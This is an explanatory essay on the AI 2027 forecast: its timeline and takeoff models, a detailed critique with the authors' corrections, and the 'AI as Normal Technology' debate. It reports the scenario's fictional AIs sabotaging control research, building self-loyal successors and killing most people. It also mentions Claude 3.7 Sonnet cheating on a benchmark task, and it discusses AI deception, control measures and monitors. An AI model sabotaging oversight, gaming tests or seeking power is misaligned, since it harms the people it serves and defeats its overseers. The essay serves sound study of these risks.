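# Critiques of AI 2027 and whether its forecast should guide safety planning

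## What AI 2027 predicted and how its timeline model worked

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, within about a year, becomes far more capable than people at every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who came from AI policy work; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, who covered computing power and security; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

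AI 2027 came with several research supplements, including a simulation of when AI would automate coding. Criticism of that model led to corrections, and the authors have since revised their dates. Whether the model was well built, whether the forecast was right and whether anyone should plan around it are separate questions, but answering each requires knowing what the authors claimed in April 2025.

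### The story and its readers

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI help. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it in February. In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies of it. Superintelligence follows in December.

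Over the same months, the systems develop their own goals. Staff notice signs that an AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, the AI builds successors loyal to itself, robots build factories through 2028 and 2029, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months successfully developing a safer way to build AI.

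The good ending in AI 2027 works partly by luck. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors tried to write a good ending that did not depend on two or three months being enough, but could not make its geopolitics realistic. He also said that they tried to get the broad claims right but thought many of the details unlikely. The particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story, for example, had a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

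Within weeks of AI 2027's release, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the site in a blog post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez said US Vice President JD Vance was among the early readers. Lifland had expected less attention and thought the title was one reason so many people focused on 2027.

### Why the first step carries the dates

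The argument has two halves. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, automated coders help build an AI that can do all of AI research, which then builds an even better AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) covers the second half. It estimates how long each step would take human researchers working without AI and with a fixed stock of chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work. It measures this speed-up with the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it.

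| Milestone | Median date, if coding falls in March 2027 | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that matches the top human specialists at every part of AI research, works faster than they do, and costs little enough that a company can run many copies. For the first multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times faster but speed up research only fivefold, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to decide which ones are worth running.

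In this table, more than a century of human work takes about a year, and critics objected early. The writer Steve Newman argued that a 250-fold speed-up requires every part of the research process to accelerate by about that much, so a single bottleneck would prevent it. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best people at all of the work, no task remains that only people can do, and the real constraint is computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thought that much better judgement about which experiments to run could yield perhaps a hundred times as much progress from the same chips. That figure extrapolates well beyond the range of human ability, where nobody has data. The forecast itself was also very uncertain, with an 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence that ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

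All these dates depend on the first one. If the second half takes about a year, a superhuman coder in 2031 means superintelligence in about 2032, and the title is wrong by several years even if every later step is right. The lengths of the two halves are also correlated. Lifland told AXRP that early automation of coding would be a sign that progress needs relatively little computing power and research, so the later steps would probably go quickly too. A late superhuman coder would suggest that progress needs more of both, and that the later steps would be slower.

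### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year for the arrival of superhuman AI when AI 2027 was published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so they were not forecasting that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work, was 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031.

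An example with invented numbers shows how the mode and median of a forecast can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 46% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027 because it is the most likely single year, though the forecaster still thinks that guess is 80% likely to be wrong. The median is 2029 because the running total is 30% at the end of 2027 and 44% at the end of 2028, and passes 50% during 2029.

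Forecasts of technology often have this shape, because a technology can arrive only so early but can be delayed almost indefinitely. The AI Futures Project gave another reason. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, none is likely enough to belong in a story made of likely events. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A scenario without such shocks will therefore tend to reach milestones earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

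### What a time horizon measures

The data under the forecast came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

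P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives a probability of 0.8. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter.

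The timeline model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. This means that Claude succeeded at about four in five coding tasks that would take a skilled person 15 minutes if they were new to the code, though Claude usually finished sooner. When METR tested tasks from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR rates at 15 minutes may therefore take one to three minutes for someone who knows the code well.

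The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and probably faster from 2024, but some doublings may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be cautious about any short run of fast doublings in the lower range.

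### Method one: extend the trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two models to estimate when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. The simpler one starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes, sets the horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder, and estimates how long the doublings in between will take. Nikola Jurkovic also co-wrote METR's paper.

Jurkovic's central estimate of the threshold was about a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough for real work, but raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people it timed were slower than experts. Both forecasters used 4.5 months for the horizon's doubling time, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between the seven-month trend since 2019 and a rate of about 3.5 months since 2024,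 which rested on few data points.

They also had to guess the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before), and 10% to doublings that slow down. Jurkovic's figures were similar. The case for acceleration is mostly conceptual. Someone who can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month project, such as planning and catching mistakes, whereas the step from one day to two seems larger.

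These choices can shift the result by years. With Lifland's central values, going from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes a little over 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take about six years from March 2025 and end in 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take about three years and end in 2028. Jurkovic's threshold requires only 10 doublings, which end in late 2028 at the constant pace or in the summer of 2027 at the accelerating one. The model then adds some months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they offer the public.

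### Method two: a benchmark and the gaps after it

Lifland gave more weight to the second model. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which experts had up to eight hours to get the best score they could. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems. They dropped one because its scores depended too much on luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly the score they thought the best person could reach. Extending a curve through past scores, they predicted that AI would reach this level in 2026.

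An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still a long way from replacing engineers, since the problems are short and self-contained and come with an automatic score. So the forecasters listed what would be missing and estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's medians were:

- 18 months for reaching tasks of about a month
- 3 for handling large codebases
- 6 for working without ready-made feedback
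- 1.4 for juggling several projects
- 1.7 for the specialised work of an AI company
- 6.9 for cost and speed
- 5.5 for anything they had overlooked

The gaps total a little over 42 months. Lifland and Jurkovic used data to help estimate the first gap and the one for cost and speed, but acknowledged that the rest were closer to guesses. They also invited forecasters from FutureSearch to make independent estimates, which totaled about 75 months.

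### From guesses to a distribution

Nobody knows these quantities, so each forecaster gave a range for nearly every one. Lifland's range for the feedback gap, for example, was 0.8 to 45 months. In each of thousands of runs, the simulation draws one value from each range and calculates the resulting date. The gaps are correlated, so a run with one hard gap tends to have others. The share of runs that give a date in a particular year is the model's probability for that year. The runs work out what the forecasters' guesses jointly imply, but add no evidence about AI.

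Within each run, the progress multiplier shortens the time to a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up algorithmic research by 5% to 60% when it saturated RE-Bench, and by several times when the superhuman coder arrived (medians of 8.5 for Lifland and 5.5 for Jurkovic). The model increases the speedup gradually between those points. They attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so the overall effect is smaller. If the overall pace averaged twice that of 2024, Lifland's 42 months would shrink to 21. From 2029, the model halves the growth of computing power, on the assumption that investment cannot keep rising so fast, and this helps lengthen the forecast's late tail.

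These were the original results for the superhuman coder. Each cell gives the median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

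The bottom row is each forecaster's overall judgement, after allowing for factors the models leave out. The FutureSearch forecasters wrote in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they added about a year for government intervention, trouble at the leading companies, and the chance that those companies would not prioritize automated coding. Lifland, who helped write both the scenario and the model, had an overall median three years later than the date in the scenario. The lower ends of the intervals show that all three put at least a 10% chance on a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

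A range like that affects choices people have to make before they know the answer. A safety researcher has to choose between work that could help within two years and work that needs ten, and a student between a doctorate and a job now. Legislators have to decide whether to write rules for systems that do not exist yet or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late.

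## titotal's critique of the timeline model and the authors' replies

On 19 June 2025, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, published a long critique of the timeline model, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the simulation, redrew its curves, and concluded that the model's structure had little justification and had been tested against almost no data. The critique covers only the forecast for the superhuman coder, and concentrates on the simpler method, which extends the time-horizon trend. Lifland, who had checked a draft for factual errors, replied within hours in a comment under the post, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. A much longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025.

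### A curve that reaches infinity

Both forecasters put 40% to 45% on superexponential growth, but their write-up described it only in words, so titotal worked out the equation. If the first doubling takes T0 and each later one takes a fraction a less, then n doublings take

t = T0 · [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(n−1)] = T0 · [1 − (1 − a)^n] / a

Solving for n, and using the fact that n doublings multiply the starting horizon H0 by 2^n, gives the horizon at time t:

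H(t) = H0 · (1 − a·t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when a is 0.1), so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks and becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T0/a. With the model's central values of 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 10%, the curve is as follows.

| Months from start | Length of the next doubling | Superexponential horizon | Plain exponential horizon |
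|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 24 | 2.1 months | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 0.9 months | 9,900 hours (five working years) | 64 hours |
| 45 | – | infinite | 256 hours |

The curve becomes infinite after T0/*a* months, which depends only on the doubling time, T0, and *a*. Whatever the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder, the curve passes that threshold by about the end of 2028 unless T0 or *a* changes. Halving *a* to 5% moves the infinite point from 45 months to 90. The forecasters gave the doubling time a range but fixed *a* at 10% in every run, without explaining the figure. Lifland added a range for *a* in an update posted to the website that June, and the authors later acknowledged that they had spent little time comparing possible functions.

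A Reddit user showed how odd the consequences could be by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, those 36 doublings take 44 months, and all later doublings fit into the following month.

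The authors replied in the December response that the starting horizon should not change unless the doubling time changes too. They think the doubling time depends on the AI's capability rather than the date, so an AI with a far shorter horizon should have a far longer doubling time. The whole curve should therefore shift to the right until the doubling time is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon. On the model's own numbers, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. That history is no more believable than the 44-month one, but the authors do not think the curve is exactly right, and they doubt that a millisecond horizon means anything.

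This means the test does not count against the 2025 forecast, which always started from a horizon of 15 minutes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought the test exposed a real flaw, and that anyone using the model with a low starting horizon would have to delay the acceleration until the horizon reached at least a few minutes. But delaying the acceleration does not give a reason to expect a curve of that shape.

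### Why doublings might get easier

The model has two separate sources of acceleration. AI helps with AI research in every run, including the runs labelled "exponential". The superexponential runs also assume that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do is easier than the last. titotal found the "exponential" label misleading, and the authors added a note that the label describes growth before AI speeds up research.

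The authors no longer rely on much of their original case for superexponential growth. The write-up had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and treated this as evidence for such growth. It is evidence against it. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and newer models only one month before theirs, the older points belong further back in time and the true trend is less steep. Lifland removed the argument. The write-up had also cited the faster doublings since 2024, but titotal thought these could equally be a one-off gain or the start of a new constant rate. The authors agreed that this was weak evidence and now rely on two conceptual arguments.

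One argument for superexponential growth is that an AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite 80% horizon. If such an AI can be built after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than any exponential. METR's own paper made this point. In titotal's view, an infinite horizon made little sense, since it would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The authors replied that they were not claiming an AI could do infinitely difficult things, only that its success rate need not fall below 80% as tasks get longer. They allow that the rate might do so on extremely long tasks, which would leave the horizon finite but enormous.

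That reasoning seems right, but it shows only that the curve must bend at some point. Growth could stay close to exponential for years before then. The authors call this conceivable but think a gradual bend is more likely.

Their other argument is about where the bend begins and develops the original point that long projects share skills such as planning. A two-minute task mostly tests whether the AI has specialised knowledge, while a long project uses the shared skills repeatedly, so an AI that acquires them should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples. An amateur can get through a week's work by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience, and there is far less material from which to learn how to do it.

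Nobody has measured this, so Lifland tried to quantify his own intuition without looking at what it implied for the model. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. By his own estimate, the published 10% was too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones, and he expects substantial acceleration to begin between weeks and months. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold from 15 minutes takes only ten doublings, and about seven of them are needed to reach a 40-hour week, so most of that forecast lies in the range where the case for acceleration is weakest.

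### The failed backcast and the bug behind it

A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The authors had not tried one before publishing. When titotal ran one using Jurkovic's figures, the model implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The backcast also put the progress multiplier below 1 in 2022, which would mean that the AI tools of that time slowed researchers down.

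The cause was the formula that raises the multiplier from its present value, about 1.1, to its value when a superhuman coder arrives, 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate. If p is the share of the distance covered, the published code calculated

m = 1.1^(1−p) · 8.5^p

Lifland had meant to apply this kind of growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the speed-up itself:

m = 1 + 0.1^(1−p) · 7.5^p

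At the halfway point, the published formula gives 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, while the intended one gives 1.87. The model averages this figure with a constant 1 for computing power, so the bug made AI progress about 2.0 times as fast as in 2024, instead of 1.4 times. When the model runs backwards in time, p becomes negative. The published formula then falls towards zero, while the intended one approaches 1, which means no help from AI.

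titotal had blamed an unjustified equation, and the authors traced the problem to a coding error. With the error fixed, the backcast of research speed came close to their estimates for past models. The superexponential curve also fitted METR's past measurements much better, while the exponential one fitted the earliest three points worse. They put much of the improved fit down to luck, and said that they would have found the bug had they run the test.

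They still give backcasts limited weight, because METR's series is short and noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties. Mowshowitz went further, arguing that the superexponential curves describe an effect that lies mostly in the future, so they need not match the past. His argument is a fair defence of the curve's shape, but backcasting is still worth doing, because in this case it exposed an error that had moved the median by about nine months.

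### The RE-Bench fit that never entered the simulation

The authors' preferred method begins with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, which they estimated by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from data that stop before the curve's halfway point. The authors set the ceiling at 2.0 by judgement. When titotal had a computer fit it instead, the curve flattened out near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland defended the authors' choice by arguing that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions already score 1.0, and he is surely right that a bad fit is no better than an informed guess.

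A bigger problem was that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead drew dates from ranges the forecasters had set themselves: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called this a clear falsehood, saying that the write-up did not list the ranges, but a table in the RE-Bench section did. titotal apologised and withdrew the word, but maintained that readers would think the model used the fitted curve.

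The authors pointed out that the write-up explained, directly under their dates, why they had departed from the fit. They added that two forecasters had given different dates, which could not have happened if both had simply used the fit. They accepted that the text was unclear and changed it. They also largely agreed with the more basic objection that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. The step was left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon data, and they dropped it from the next version.

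In the gap estimates that follow the RE-Bench step, titotal found one inconsistency with the rest of the simulation. The gap for handling large codebases assumed a three-month doubling time, but by that stage the superexponential runs had already shortened it to little more than one month. The authors conceded that this might be true. The general objection to the gaps was that they are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, with no good way to check them. Mowshowitz basically agreed, and would have used the gaps only to inform a simpler estimate. Lifland thinks that forecasters who leave such factors out of a model just end up adjusting for them by intuition afterwards, where nobody can inspect the numbers.

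### A publicised graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a single rising curve drawn through METR's data points. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, although the simulation used 10%. The first version also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the simulation and was only meant to give a rough sense of it.

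This mattered because the authors had used the graph as evidence. When new OpenAI models fell near its line, Alexander wrote that they supported one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo wrote that it was far too early to call, but that the data seemed consistent with superexponential growth.

Lifland responded to the critique by plotting actual simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them. While preparing the December response, the authors found that the curve also did not match its caption. A coding mistake had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, when it should have made each doubling of the horizon 15% easier. The resulting curve lay at the edge of the model's runs, with higher horizons in 2025 than a typical run.

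The authors apologised but thought titotal had overstated the importance of the mistake. They argued that because the drawn line was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, the same data would have looked even better for short timelines against the model's actual path. They may be right, in which case the graph did not make the model look better than it was. But for two months readers were judging the forecast by comparing new results with a line the model had not produced.

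### Six curves through the same points

METR's series had 11 data points when the critique appeared, and METR had declined to fit anything more complex than an exponential to them. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, and saw almost no difference in how well they matched the past data. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then presented six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore, but endorsed none of them.

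| Assumption about growth | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
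| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The authors agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit well on their own blog. It implies that the data are consistent with both a superhuman coder within a year and none at all, so the forecast depends on which story a forecaster finds most convincing. Lifland found gradual acceleration less plausible than his own curve, but called this an intuition. The authors also partly accepted that the model's wide intervals were still too narrow.

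### How far the forecast moved

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for useful criticism. It gave $500 to titotal and $500 to Peter Johnson, who had separately examined how the starting horizon affects the model's results. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the team's overall median, then edited his comment to say it plausibly would.

According to the December response, fixing the multiplier bug alone delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months in the time horizon method with Lifland's estimates. All the corrections prompted by the two critics, plus a few small ones of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A 27-month delay is large for a forecast named after a year, though a 30% chance is still far from negligible.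 The authors regard revisions of this size as normal in a young field and reject the verdict that the model was bad.

Whether the model deserved that verdict depends partly on the standard used to judge it. titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone relied on it to make decisions. The authors replied that nobody can yet validate all the factors that matter, and Mowshowitz thought the critique held a forecast to the standards of physics. He also guessed that progress would be slower than the authors expected.

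The main technical disagreement is still how much weight to give superexponential growth. After the critique, the authors decided their original weight of 45% was too low, even as their overall timelines grew longer. For their next model, they chose a central value of 8% for how much easier each doubling gets. Lifland estimated in his June comment that someone who was very confident that doublings do not get easier on their own, but accepted the rest of the model, should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

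## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

titotal accepted that the arrival date of a superhuman coder was worth modelling and disputed how the authors had modelled it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think that date matters far less than the authors suppose. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, on 14 April 2025, eleven days after AI 2027 and by coincidence. In it they treat AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

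Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species, not to suggest that its effects will be minor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They later wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also do not think normal means predictable. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had expected did not materialise.

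### Four stages, each with a speed limit

The argument depends on separating what researchers can build from what society does with it.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is costly |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | Mistakes in real use are expensive, and much workplace knowledge is unwritten |
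| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People need time to change habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Firms have to reorganise, and norms and laws have to change |

Games and driving show how much the length of the second stage can vary. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely run large-scale road tests with cars that still drove poorly.

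The failure of one hospital tool shows why institutions are cautious about AI. Epic, a medical software company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions, such as of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.

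Electrification is Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

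Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mainly from using AI, and the stages between a new method and its widespread use would still take time. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in the essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor told new converts that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that people should not accept the thesis because of a weak model or reject it because of a breakthrough the next day.

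### Who has to adopt AI first

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It first objected that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most conservative ones. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

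Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They also noted that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Their argument seems to have been the stronger one for the ordinary economy of 2024 and 2025.

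The AI Futures Project pointed out that the AI 2027 scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than by the ordinary economy. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and already use their newest models in their own research. If that research produced a superintelligence, the company could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

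Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove external limits by improving its own design. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires trials on people and organisations, and societies will not let AI developers run those at will. The AI Futures Project thinks such limits are weaker than they appear. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may mostly reflect how much data present-day AI requires. This is a good objection to the driving example, but a more efficient learner would still have to wait for patients in a drug trial to get better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

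### Capability and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of ranking AI and people on a single scale of intelligence. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think the useful comparison is between AI acting alone and people acting with AI. They consider chess a poor guide because it rewards fast calculation much more than most real work does.

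They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, though, capable systems would also have to acquire power. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent this, and therefore focus on alignment, which means making AI act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the power out of reach. They draw on methods that engineers already use:

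- giving a system only the access its task requires
- automatic shut-offs when it crosses a safety threshold
- audits before and during use
- making its actions reversible
- having simpler, more reliable AI watch over more capable AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want control over their AI systems, because unreliable AI loses money. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and later closed. Where markets fail, as they arguably did with social media, Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should step in. They also expect human work to consist increasingly of supervising AI and specifying what it should do.

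The AI Futures Project agrees that control matters while AI is near human level, but does not expect it to suffice for long. In AI 2027's better ending, a mediocre control system buys humanity some time. The project argues that ordinary security works against ordinary criminals, but an agency facing a hostile intelligence service must also make sure its own staff are loyal. It finds the dispute over the word "intelligence" unhelpful. It may be unclear whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was plainly smarter than a tree shrew, and AI could open up a gap that large.

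Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified systems and needs separate study. This is the largest gap in their argument that people will stay in control of AI. Fear of losing a war gives generals a reason to hand decisions to AI, one that a taxi company doesn't have. The AI Futures Project adds that armed forces depend on the same civilian companies that governments would have to regulate.

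### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

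Narayanan and Kapoor doubt several assumptions behind the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world's resources. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be withdrawn and fixed long before anyone gave it a factory to run. One objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on further defences if those fail.

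The AI Futures Project objected that nuclear war does not fit the contrast, since forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. It also compared the category of speculative risks to the early response to Covid-19, when some people dismissed a pandemic as speculative because it required unproven assumptions, and the conclusive evidence came too late to prepare.

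This warning is fair, but it only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They want more research on uncertain risks, and astronomers did not ignore the asteroid YR4. Timing is a harder problem for them. Astronomers had seven years to measure an orbit, whereas nobody knows whether research on misalignment will give an answer before the systems in question exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to plan beyond the world of advanced AI that they describe. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories, but not for computers. The AI 2027 team took this to imply a delay of perhaps 50 to 100 years, though they stressed that this was their own guess. They replied that early action can help even with distant problems. Antibiotic resistance, for example, would be less serious now if doctors had prescribed more carefully decades ago.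 Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to watch for change as it happens, and plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform the real world.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

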